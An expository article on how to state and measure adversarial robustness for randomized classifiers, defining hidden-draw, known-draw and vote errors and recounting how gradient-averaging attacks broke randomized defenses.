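# Stating robustness claims for randomized classifiers

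## Randomized classifiers and what a robustness claim about them must cover

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "truck" to a photograph or "malicious" to a file. Most neural-network classifiers are deterministic, so they give the same photograph the same label every time. A randomized classifier also uses a random draw, a value that the defender's system generates for each classification, so its label for the same photograph can change between runs. Engineers build randomized classifiers mainly to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to cause a wrong label. Researchers disagree about how much the randomness helps, partly because robustness figures with the same name measure different things.

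### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes adversarial examples as samples that stay close to an original but change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. A robustness claim must therefore state how much the attacker may change an input. The perturbation set of an input x contains every altered version x' that the claim allows the attacker to submit.

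For images, researchers most often limit the ℓ∞ ("l-infinity") distance, which is the largest change to any single color value. An ordinary image file stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. At radius 8/255, the perturbation set contains every x' with

max over i of |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255

on a scale where 1 is full brightness. The attacker may shift all the values at once, each by up to 8 levels, in whatever combination does the most harm.

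This radius is a convention. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, uses it for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, assuming that the true label should stay the same throughout the set. This assumption mostly holds, with exceptions. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a model with 73.71% accuracy under attack. When people looked at the attacked images that this model got wrong, they misread many of them too, so some of the model's "errors" are on images that no longer have a clear right answer.

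Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker has little or no knowledge of it, though they may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how a small change in each color value would affect the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The attacker then moves all the values a small step in the direction that increases the loss, pulls the result back into the perturbation set if it has left it, and repeats. Defenders can use the same procedure in adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes this training as a minimization wrapped around a maximization. The maximization finds a damaging x', and the minimization adjusts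 the network to label that x' correctly.

For a deterministic classifier, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly for every x' in the perturbation set. Nobody can compute this exactly for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The strongest labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.28% under the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks. The average robust accuracy is 53.44%.

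Croce and colleagues excluded randomized classifiers from that list for two reasons. First, randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, so standard attacks fail for reasons that may have nothing to do with real robustness. Second, if the label varies between runs on the same input, "even the definition of robust accuracy differs" from the deterministic one, they write. The deterministic definition does not cover an input that the classifier gets right on 90 runs out of 100.

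### Where the randomness enters

Write the classifier as f(x, r), where r is the draw. Defenders have put r in nearly every part of the pipeline.

The simplest place to add randomness is the input. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) resizes a 299-by-299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then places it at random in a 331-by-331 frame padded with zeros. This gives 12,528 possible patterns for one image. The resizing and padding are two new layers in front of the network, which needs no retraining. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) combines many individually weak image transformations, applying a random selection of them in random order. Other defenses just add random noise to the pixels.

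A classifier can also randomize its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, keep a random subset of each layer's activations and set the rest to zero. Their procedure samples m times with replacement. The probability of picking activation hⱼ on each draw is its share of the layer's total magnitude, pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ|hₖ|, so larger activations are more likely to survive. The procedure then divides each surviving activation by its probability of surviving, 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ᵐ, to keep the layer's expected output the same. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) discusses this method alongside two related defenses: defensive dropout, which drops activations regardless of their size, and a defense that adds Gaussian noise before each convolutional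 layer.

Some defenses randomize the network's weights (its learned parameters), and Sitawarin (2022), in *Demystify Random Transform Defenses*, lists these defenses as a separate family. A coarser version trains several complete networks and picks one at random for each query. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* examines ensembles with as few as two networks, where the choice is a (possibly weighted) coin toss.

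In diffusion purification, the defender adds random noise to the incoming image, hoping to mask the attacker's alteration. A diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from images, then reconstructs a clean image for an ordinary classifier to label.

In randomized smoothing, the system makes many noisy copies of the input, labels each copy and returns the most common label. Despite the name, the vote classifier, which returns the most likely label over all possible noise draws, contains no randomness. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes the smoothed classifier, defined as an exact average over the noise, as deterministic. A deployed system can sample only finitely many copies, so its label can vary between runs, mostly on inputs where the vote is close. Smoothing certificates prove that no input within some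 distance changes the vote classifier's label.

Randomness during training is a different matter. Nearly all neural networks start from random weights and see their training data in random order, and none of that makes the finished classifier random. A recent example is hardware noise. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, trained networks on a graphics processor that ran below its normal voltage, which caused small random arithmetic errors throughout training, and found that the resulting networks resisted PGD better than networks trained at normal voltage. They deploy at normal voltage, where the outputs are fully deterministic, so ordinary robust accuracy applies and the attacker has no draw to guess. Dropout shows how easily the two cases blur. Dhillon and colleagues tested it on already trained networks, on networks that used it in both training and testing,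 and on networks that used it in training only. Only the networks in the last group are deterministic when they answer a query. (Dropout added no notable robustness in any of the three.)

A defender who draws random numbers at test time can make a fresh draw for every query or reuse a fixed one, for instance by resetting a random seed before each prediction. With a fixed draw, the classifier always gives the same output for the same input. The choice affects what an attacker can learn. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the attacker knows the defense's algorithm, but it allows the defender to keep a small secret, similar to an encryption key, if the secret is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness qualifies as long as the attacker knows its distribution, but a single fixed random vector added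 to the network's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

### Why a hidden draw looked promising

An attacker running PGD tailors x' to one particular function. These defenses label x' with a slightly different function, in the hope that x' may no longer fool it. Xie and colleagues reasoned that iterative attacks tend to overfit the network they target, that resizing and padding may destroy the structure of the perturbation, and that the attacker does not know which resizing and padding the defender will apply.

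Early results for randomized classifiers looked excellent. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all the tested networks had labeled correctly, a strong iterative attack cut one plain network's accuracy to 0%. Randomly resizing and padding the attacked images raised it to 96.9%. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the defense took second place among 107 teams in a 2017 competition. "Randomization at inference time makes the network much more robust to adversarial images," Xie and colleagues wrote, especially against iterative attacks, including white-box ones. Raff and colleagues, who reported accuracies up to 24 times those of earlier work, argued that against an omnipotent adversary, randomness offers "a decision process that the adversary can not trivially circumvent".

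Dhillon and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for randomization. They describe attack and defense as a zero-sum game in which the attacker knows the defender's policy. The best policy in such games is generally a mixed strategy, a random choice among moves, because an opponent can exploit a predictable move. The argument is sound, but it shows only that some random defense may beat every deterministic one available to the defender. It doesn't show that a given random defense is any good, and activation pruning takes its probabilities from the sizes of the activations, not from a solution to the game.

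The experiments also had a gap. The 0% and 96.9% above come from an attacker who did not know the random layers existed. Xie and colleagues also tried attackers who knew of the layers and optimized against one pattern or a preselected group of patterns, but they ruled out an attack on all 12,528 patterns as computationally impossible. But an attacker only needs an x' that fools most patterns, and a modest random sample of patterns is enough to search for one. Attacks that average over sampled draws in this way later broke many randomized defenses, and *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* found that a tuned defense of the Raff type was not robust either. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, quote both statements of the hope to dispute them, and conclude that randomness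 is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a robust defense.

### What an assurance case needs from the claim

Anyone deciding whether to deploy such a classifier needs more than a benchmark score. Safety engineers write an assurance case, a document that contains a claim about the system, evidence such as test results or proofs, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The top claim is the one that the rest of the document supports. For a malware filter, it might concern how often an altered malicious file gets through. The evidence might be the record of an attack campaign and a review of the code that generates the random numbers, and the argument would have to explain why those attacks were strong enough to count as evidence.

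"The classifier is robust because its preprocessing is random" can't serve as a top claim, since no result would contradict it. Carlini and colleagues argue that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and that a claim about a defense is often impossible or trivially easy to refute without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The threat model also determines which attacks count against the defense. If a defense promises safety within one perturbation set, an attack from outside that set may be useful research, but Carlini and colleagues do not consider the defense broken by it.

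The usual threat model does not specify what to measure when a classifier is randomized, and two early defenses were evaluated differently. Xie and colleagues ran their defense three times and reported the average accuracy, so an image that the classifier gets right on 60% of random draws contributes about 0.6 to the score. Dhillon and colleagues averaged the network's output over several passes. Under a majority vote over many draws, the same image counts as correct almost every time. Both scores are legitimate, but they are not directly comparable. A testable claim must specify the scoring rule, what the attacker knows about the draw, and how many times the attacker may submit. The number of submissions matters because an attacker who can resubmit the same image needs only one of the 40% of draws that the classifier gets wrong.

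### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

"The probability of a wrong label is 1%" can refer to three unrelated sources of chance.

One source of randomness is the defender's draw. An evaluator can measure the error probability over this draw by running the classifier repeatedly on a fixed attacked input x', with a fresh draw each time, and counting the errors. This is unusually easy once x' is given, because the defender designed the distribution and can sample from it at will.

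Another is the variety of naturally occurring inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, study what they call probabilistic robustness, the chance that a label stays correct when a random perturbation δ hits the input:

PR(x, γ) = Pr over δ of [f(x + δ) = y],

where y is the correct label and γ is the largest size of perturbation they consider. The classifier f can be perfectly deterministic here. Chance comes from the world, as with sensor noise or bad weather, and nobody is choosing δ to do harm. A high score of this kind says little about attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that methods designed to raise it generally gave up robustness to worst-case perturbations, whereas adversarial training improved both. Random testing can also miss rare failures altogether: by the arithmetic of Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a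 fault that occurs once in a billion. An attacker who follows the gradient may find it in seconds.

The third is the chance that anyone attacks at all. It depends on money, motives and access, so experiments on the classifier can't measure it. Carlini and colleagues remark, for example, that real-world adversaries may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. This is relevant to a risk assessment, but it describes the attackers and can change quickly while the classifier stays the same.

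Suppose that one random perturbation in a billion fools a classifier. An attacker finds one that works on 30% of the classifier's random draws, and the operator estimates a 1% chance of an attack this year. If the attacker tries once, the risk of a successful attack this year is 0.3%. That figure may be reasonable for planning, but it would be badly misleading as a robustness claim, because the classifier fails 30% of the time when attacked. The one-in-a-billion figure doesn't affect either risk, because the attacker chose the perturbation.

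The draw r is the only source of chance that an attacker may be unable to override, and only under certain conditions. NIST lists control of the source code, including the random number generator, among the capabilities an attacker might have, and this control would let the attacker choose r as well as x'. Without it, the attacker may still see or predict r before choosing x'. An attacker who knows r needs an x' that fools only one function, rather than one that fools many at once.

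## Why the order of worst case and probability matters

Suppose a defender has three classifiers, A, B and C, and picks one uniformly at random each time an image arrives. All three label a certain photograph correctly. In the photograph's perturbation set, x₁ fools only A, x₂ fools only B, x₃ fools only C, and no other image fools any of them.

An attacker who has to submit an image before the defender picks a classifier succeeds one time in three. An attacker who learns the pick first always succeeds. If the defender runs all three classifiers and returns the majority label, no image in the set succeeds. On a test set of such photographs, robust accuracy would be 67%, 0% and 100% respectively, and each figure is a correct measurement of a different quantity.

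### Three errors for one input

Let x be an input with correct label y, and let x' range over the perturbation set of x. As before, f(x', r) is the label the classifier assigns to x' when the random draw is r.

The hidden-draw error is the highest misclassification probability that the attacker can force with a single x', chosen before the defender makes the draw:

H(x, y) = max over x' of Pr over r [f(x', r) ≠ y].

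The known-draw error is the probability of a draw for which some x' works:

K(x, y) = Pr over r [some x' has f(x', r) ≠ y].

The vote error belongs to the vote classifier. Because that classifier is deterministic, its error on one input is either 0 or 1:

V(x, y) = 1 if, at some x', a wrong label is at least as likely as y; otherwise 0.

(This counts a tie as an error.)

H and K apply the worst case over x' and the probability over r in opposite orders. Each formula, read from left to right, gives the order of moves. In H the attacker chooses x' before r is drawn, while in K the attacker chooses after seeing r and can pick a different x' for each r. A table of the example shows the difference.

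| Submitted image | A | B | C | Error probability | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | wrong | right | right | 1/3 | right |
| x₂ | right | wrong | right | 1/3 | right |
| x₃ | right | right | wrong | 1/3 | right |

The hidden-draw error is 1/3, the largest error probability in any row. The known-draw error, K, is the fraction of classifiers with at least one "wrong" in their column. All three have one, so K = 1. The vote error is 0 because no row has a majority of "wrong" entries.

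The ambiguity arises only when the classifier involves a random draw. A deterministic classifier has only one column, so the three errors coincide. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) likewise treats the usual success rate against a deterministic classifier as a special case of its own notion, which it defines through a game between attacker and defender.

Averaging each error over the data gives an error rate for the whole classifier, and one minus that rate is a robust accuracy. For any fixed r, the classifier is deterministic and has an ordinary error rate under attack. The average of that rate over all draws of r is the averaged known-draw error, K. In the example, A, B and C each have a 100% error rate under attack on their own, so the averaged K is also 100%.

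### Which error the literature reports

Most theoretical work on randomized classifiers uses the hidden-draw error, usually under the name "adversarial risk". In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) take the probability of a wrong label at x' as the loss, let the attacker maximize it over the perturbation set, and average the result over the data. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) let the attacker look for the one perturbation that minimizes the ensemble's expected accuracy. This is the right quantity under their stated assumption that the system samples the classifier independently of the input, so no adversary can tamper with the choice. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) keep the same order in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*.

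Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, write the averaged hidden-draw error as

The adversarial risk of a randomized classifier that draws its parameters θ from a distribution μ is R(μ) = E over (x, y) [ sup over x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε of E over θ from μ [ l(θ, (x', y)) ] ]. The supremum is outside the expectation over θ, so the adversary chooses x' to maximize the average loss over μ, without knowing which θ will be drawn.

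In the formula, θ stands for the parameters of one classifier, which the defender draws from the distribution μ, so θ corresponds to r. The loss l is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average over θ is the probability of a wrong label at x'. The condition d(x, x') ≤ ε defines the perturbation set, and "sup" (supremum) is the maximum over that set, or the least upper bound if no x' attains a maximum. The outer E averages over the data. Swapping the sup with the inner E would turn the formula into the averaged known-draw error.

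Meunier and colleagues illustrate why the order matters with points on a line. Half of the data sits at 0 and has the label −1. A quarter sits at −1 and a quarter at +1, both with the label +1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. Classifier f₁ assigns +1 only to points left of −1/2, and f₂ assigns +1 only to points right of +1/2. Each classifier alone gets a quarter of the data wrong without an attack and all of it wrong under attack.

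Suppose the defender now picks f₁ or f₂ by tossing a fair coin. The attacker moves the points with label +1 to 0, where both classifiers output −1, so the error probability for these points is 1. For a point that starts at 0, moving it left fools only f₁ and moving it right fools only f₂, so its hidden-draw error is 1/2. The average hidden-draw error is ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 3/4. The averaged known-draw error stays at 1, because an attacker who sees the coin can always move the point to where the chosen classifier is wrong.

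Meunier and colleagues prove that an attacker gains nothing against a fixed μ by choosing x' at random. If the attacker chooses randomly among several x', its success probability is the average of their error probabilities, which can't be higher than the largest of them. In the three-classifier example, an attacker who picks among x₁, x₂ and x₃ at random still succeeds one time in three. So the definition of H can allow only one x' without understating what the attacker can achieve.

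They also prove that if both sides may randomize, the value of the game is the same whether the defender or the attacker has to announce a strategy first. A strategy here is a distribution, such as "toss a fair coin", and neither side sees the outcome of the other's coin. The order of worst case and probability still matters, because an attacker who sees the outcome is playing a different game, and its value can be much worse for the defender.

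The known-draw error, K, is missing from much of this work because label distributions are not enough to compute it. Pinot and colleagues describe a randomized classifier as a rule that gives each input a probability distribution over labels, which determines only H and V. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ in the example all fooled A, and nothing fooled B or C, each image would still have an error probability of 1/3, so the label distributions, H and V would stay the same. But K would fall from 1 to 1/3, because a defender who picked B or C would be safe. K depends on which inputs fail under the same draw, so an evaluator who gets a fresh draw with each query can't measure it. Measuring it requires control of the random seed or access to the separate classifiers.

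### Hidden-draw error never exceeds known-draw error

Let x' be any point in the perturbation set. If f(x', r) is wrong for a draw r, then at least one point in the set, namely x', is misclassified under that draw. The probability of a wrong label at x' is therefore at most K(x, y). This holds for every x', including the worst one, so H(x, y) ≤ K(x, y). Averaging over the data preserves the inequality.

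K and H are equal when a single x' fools every draw that the attacker can fool at all. The difference K − H is what the attacker loses on this input by not knowing the draw. It may be small in practice, because perturbations that fool one network often fool others. Dbouk and Shanbhag say this transfer is why it's hard to build two classifiers that can't both be fooled by the same perturbation.

With M possible draws, the difference between H and K is also limited. The draws that the attacker can fool have a total probability of K, and there are at most M of them, so at least one has probability K/M or more. The attacker can target that draw, so H ≥ K/M. The three-classifier example reaches this limit, with H = 1/3 and K = 1. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove a more general bound for random ensembles. It also gives 1/3 for three classifiers that each fail on every input under attack, so the defender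 can't do better than the example with such classifiers.

The difference between H and K can be larger when there are more possible draws. The resizing and padding defense of Xie and colleagues has 12,528 patterns, so even if an attacker who knew the pattern always succeeded, the hidden-draw error H could in principle be as low as 1/12,528, or about 0.008%. With continuous noise, H can be 0 while K is 1. So we can't infer from a high K whether a given defense has a high or low H.

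Gaussian noise gives a concrete case of a guarantee that holds in one order and not in the other. Pinot and colleagues add noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and pass the result to a deterministic network. They consider an attacker who can move the image by an ℓ2 (straight-line) distance of at most α. The noisy versions of the original and the altered image then have overlapping distributions, and the network can't separate them better than the overlap permits. It follows that

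averaged H ≤ error rate without attack + 2Φ(α/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If α is a quarter of σ, the attack adds at most 10 percentage points. If α equals σ, it adds at most 38. Their CIFAR-10 models label over 82% of unaltered images correctly, with a guaranteed robust accuracy of 45% at α = 0.5.

This argument does not apply when the attacker knows the noise n. The system outputs the network's label for x' + n, which is a deterministic function of x' once n is known, so the attacker can run PGD on it as if the defense were absent. The inequality above does not bound K, which may be close to 1 for the same model at the same radius.

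Because H ≤ K, an attack that succeeds without knowledge of the draw gives a lower bound on both H and K, and a proof that K is small shows that H is small too. But someone who fixes the seed, attacks the resulting network and succeeds every time has shown only that K is large. In the three-classifier example, this attack would work on every photograph even though the hidden-draw error is 1/3.

### Probabilistic safety of Bayesian networks

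Research on Bayesian neural networks mostly puts the probability outside the worst case. These networks have a probability distribution over their weights, learned from data, instead of fixed values. Each draw is a set of weights w, which gives an ordinary network.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, ask how likely it is that a sampled network behaves well on an entire region of inputs. For an input region T and a set S of acceptable outputs, they define

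P_safe(T, S) = Pr over w [for every x' in T, the output of network w lies in S].

If T is the perturbation set of x, and S contains exactly the outputs that give the correct label, then P_safe = 1 − K. Wicker and colleagues build S around the network's own prediction at x, so in their version the equation also requires that prediction to be correct. In the three-classifier example, P_safe = 0 because none of the three is safe on all of T, even though each image in T gets the correct label with probability at least 2/3. Wicker and colleagues state the general relation that P_safe is at most the lowest probability of an acceptable output at any single point of T, which is H ≤ K in terms of safety.

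Computing P_safe exactly is infeasible. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) explains that the exact calculation would require the total probability of all the safe weights, and that even checking one set of weights is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for all cases.

Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound instead. They sample a set of weights and put a box around it, with an interval for each weight. They then calculate, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take for any x' in T and any weights in the box. If the output range lies inside S, every network in the box is safe. They repeat this for other samples and add up the probabilities of the safe boxes, provided the boxes don't overlap. The sum can't exceed P_safe, so one minus the sum is a proven upper bound on K, and therefore on H. The method gave useful bounds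 within minutes for networks with millions of weights.

The bound can still be far from the true value, since a box has to hold all the weights at once. With a million independent weights, each inside its interval with probability 99.9999%, the box has a probability of only about 37%. Wider intervals would raise this probability, but they also make it harder to prove that the box is safe.

Whether K is the right quantity depends on how the network is deployed. Suppose a manufacturer samples one network for each device it sells. A buyer can study their device's network at leisure, and K is the expected share of devices for which a harmful version of this photograph exists. If a server instead samples new weights for each query and keeps them secret, K would overstate the risk from a single query, and H is the appropriate measure.

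"Probabilistic robustness" has two meanings in this field. Zhang and colleagues use it for robustness to random perturbations. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* uses it for the case where the weights are random and the perturbation is the worst one, and lists "probabilistic safety" and "adversarial robustness" as other names for the same problem. A report that gives "probabilistic robustness: 0.95" without a formula could mean either.

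### Voting can at most double the error

Voting affects the amount of computation as well as the error. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2022), in the journal version of their paper, point out that a randomized classifier needs only one evaluation per label, whereas smoothing needs many. Despite these extra evaluations, the vote can be less robust than a single draw, but only by a limited amount.

Suppose the vote fails for some input. At some x', then, a wrong label is at least as likely as y. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so y has a probability of at most 1/2, and the error probability at x' is at least 1/2. Hence H(x, y) ≥ 1/2 wherever V(x, y) = 1, and it follows that V ≤ 2H for every input. Averaging over the data gives

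averaged V ≤ 2 × averaged H.

This is an instance of Markov's inequality, under which a non-negative quantity with average h is at least c in at most a fraction h/c of cases. Here c is 1/2, so the bound is 2h. A classifier with an averaged hidden-draw error of 10% therefore has a vote error of at most 20%.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this bound with a safety margin η. The share of inputs whose hidden-draw error is 1/2 − η or more is at most 2h/(1 − 2η). With η = 0.1, the factor multiplying h rises from 2 to 2.5. The proof needs the margin because a real system votes over finitely many draws, so the result can be wrong when the vote is close.

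The vote can do worse than a single draw. Suppose the same three classifiers sort photographs into two classes, and on every photograph one x' fools exactly two of them: A and B on a third of the photographs, B and C on another third, and A and C on the rest. Under attack, each classifier alone fails on two thirds of the photographs, and the averaged hidden-draw error is also 2/3, but the majority vote fails on every photograph.

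No similar bound exists in the other direction. In the original example, the vote error is 0 while H is 1/3. The difference can be larger with ten classes. If the correct label has a probability of 11% at the worst x' and the nine wrong labels share the other 89% equally, the vote is right but a single draw is wrong 89% of the time. So a low vote error is no evidence that a system that uses one draw per query is robust.

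### What an average over the data hides

Voting helps on inputs where the attacker fools a minority of draws and hurts where the attacker fools a majority. The averaged hidden-draw error doesn't show how many inputs of each kind there are. Three two-class systems, each with an average of exactly 10%, illustrate this.

| System | Hidden-draw error of its inputs | Averaged H | Vote error |
|---|---|---|---|
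| Even | 10% on every input | 10% | 0% |
| Concentrated | 100% on a tenth of inputs, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% |
| Borderline | 50% on a fifth of inputs, 0% on the rest | 10% | 20% |

All three systems would have the same benchmark result. In the even system, no input is safe, and an attacker who can retry with fresh draws will eventually succeed on any of them. In the concentrated system, nine inputs in ten are safe and the attacker always succeeds on the tenth. If that tenth consists of stop signs, the average is not very reassuring. The borderline system reaches the factor-of-two limit when ties count as errors.

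A claim can keep this information by naming two numbers: for at least a share s of inputs, the worst-case error probability is at most t. As a formula,

Pr over (x, y) [H(x, y) ≤ t] ≥ s.

The outer probability is over inputs, and the inner one (inside H) is over the random draw. The attacker chooses x' after the input comes up but before the draw. The even system satisfies the claim with s = 100% and t = 10%, and the concentrated system does so with s = 90% and t = 0. Replacing H with K gives the corresponding claim for an attacker who knows the draw.

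A threshold claim is usually more informative than an average. If at least 95% of inputs have a hidden-draw error of at most 5%, the average error is at most 0.95 × 5% + 5% = 9.75%, even if the attacker always wins on the remaining inputs. The vote is also right on at least 95% of inputs, because 5% is below 1/2. If we know only that the average error is 9.75%, Markov's inequality gives a vote error of at most 19.5% and no information about how many inputs have an error below 5%.

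Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019) gave a definition of this kind in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*. A classifier is robust with parameters α, ε and γ if, for at most a share γ of inputs, some perturbation of size up to α shifts the output distribution by more than ε. Here γ corresponds to 1 − s. One of their measures of the shift is total variation distance, which for labels is the largest change in the probability of any set of labels. If an unaltered input has error probability e and this distance is at most ε, its hidden-draw error is at most e + ε.

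But ε limits how much the output distribution changes, while t limits the error, so a classifier can have a small ε and still be wrong often. A classifier that ignores the image and guesses uniformly never shifts its distribution, so it meets the 2019 definition with ε = 0 and γ = 0, yet with ten classes it is wrong 90% of the time. A stability claim therefore needs a separate accuracy claim, whereas a claim about t covers both, because H counts every wrong label, whether or not the attack caused it.

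Threshold claims take little extra work to evaluate. An evaluator who estimates the error probability of each attacked input already has the numbers for every t, and only has to report them before averaging. As with ordinary robust accuracy, a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is, in this case by inflating the measured share s.

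## How averaging over the randomness broke randomized defenses

The first attacks on randomized classifiers were weak. Dhillon and colleagues tested activation pruning with a single gradient step. Xie and colleagues optimized against a few fixed resizing patterns, and their classifier was still correct about a third of the time. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) instead averaged the gradient over many random draws, which reduced both defenses to 0% accuracy.

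### Why the gradient from one draw misleads an attacker

PGD nudges every color value in the direction that increases the loss. Let ℓ(x', r) be the loss at x' when the draw is r. An attacker who can't see the draw wants an x' whose loss is high on average over r. But one run of the classifier gives the gradient for only one value of r, and following that gradient can lower the average loss.

Suppose brightening a pixel by one level raises the loss by 1 for three quarters of the draws and lowers it by 5 for the rest. On average, brightening lowers the loss by 0.5, so the attacker should darken the pixel. But the gradient from a single draw points toward brightening three times out of four. Averaging the gradient over ten draws gives the right direction about 76% of the time, and averaging over 100 draws gives it about 98% of the time.

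Athalye and colleagues say a defense has "obfuscated gradients" when its design leaves an attacker without a useful gradient, and they identify randomness as one of three causes. The perturbation set may still contain an x' that fools the classifier on nearly every random draw, but that PGD doesn't find.

### Expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single-draw gradient with an average. The attacker starts at x, or at a random point near it, and repeats four steps:

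1. Sample k fresh draws r₁, …, rₖ from the defender's distribution.
2. Compute the loss gradient at the current x' for each draw, and average the k gradients.
3. Move each color value by a small amount α, up or down according to the sign of its averaged gradient.
4. If x' has left the perturbation set, return it to the nearest point inside.

In one line,

x' ← project[ x' + α · sign( (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ℓ(x', rⱼ) ) ].

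The method works because the gradient of an expectation is the expectation of the gradient:

∇ E over r [ℓ(x', r)] = E over r [∇ℓ(x', r)].

With finitely many possible draws, the average loss is a weighted sum, so its gradient is the same weighted sum of the individual gradients. The same holds for continuous draws under mild conditions. The average of k sampled gradients is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient the attacker wants. This requires that the distribution of r not change with x'. In activation pruning it does change, because the pruning probabilities depend on the activations, which depend on the image. Averaging then only approximates the gradient, but the approximation was good enough for the attack.

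EOT uses the defender's distribution but never the draw itself, so the error probability it reaches is a lower bound on the hidden-draw error.

An attack with T steps and k draws per step computes T × k gradients, so 100 steps with 20 draws each take as much computation as 2,000 steps of ordinary PGD. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, state that if the single-draw gradient has variance V, the average over k draws has mean squared error V/k. The typical error therefore shrinks with the square root of k, and halving it takes four times as many draws. The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible draws, so the 12,528 resizing patterns are not an obstacle in themselves.

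The extra computation an attack needs doesn't count as robustness either. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense isn't more robust than another just because it takes ten seconds to attack instead of one.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced EOT in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) for physical objects, not for randomized defenses. A camera sees an object from changing angles and in changing light, so an attacker who wants the object to fool a classifier has to optimize an average over those conditions. The calculation is the same when the defender supplies the random transformations.

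### When a transformation has no useful gradient

Some defenses use operations that an attacker can't differentiate, such as rounding each color value to one of eight levels. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD leaves the input unchanged. Averaging gradients over random draws doesn't help, because the gradient is zero on each draw.

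Athalye and colleagues get around this with a substitute gradient, which they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). A forward pass through the network computes the loss, and a backward pass multiplies the layers' derivatives together to get the gradient. The attacker runs the real transformation in the forward pass, so the loss is the true one. In the backward pass, the attacker uses the derivative of a smooth function that behaves similarly.

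For many defenses, the substitute can be very crude. A transformation that cleans up an image should return something close to the original, so the attacker can pretend it does nothing and use a derivative of 1. The attacker then computes the network's gradient at the transformed image and applies it to the original. The resulting direction is slightly off, so the attack often needs more iterations. Using the substitute in the forward pass as well is much less effective, and it did not work at all against one defense.

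If a transformation is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker samples k draws, computes a substitute gradient for each, and averages.

### The randomized defenses that fell in 2018

The 2018 study covers nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model its designers had chosen. Against the randomized defenses, the attacker knew the network and the distribution of the random draw but not the value drawn.

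An attack with k = 10 broke stochastic activation pruning, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031 (about 8/255). The attack also needed a numerical fix because the defense divides by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode. Without the fix, this numerical problem could have made the pruned network look robust.

The strongest attack by Xie and colleagues against random resizing and padding had left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network originally labeled correctly. EOT reduced this to 0.0% at radius 0.031. The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and the attacker had to make the classifier return a specific wrong label chosen at random in advance. An attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier on all ten random draws, and EOT succeeded on every photograph.

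The ten-out-of-ten rule makes this result much stronger than an average would be. An x' that fools 90% of draws passes such a test only 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. For all 1,000 photographs to pass, the error probability must have been close to 1 for nearly all of them. The hidden-draw error was therefore close to 1 too, and so were the known-draw error and the vote error. No choice of scoring rule would have rescued the defense. (Activation pruning did slightly better under this rule, with accuracy below 10% instead of 0%.)

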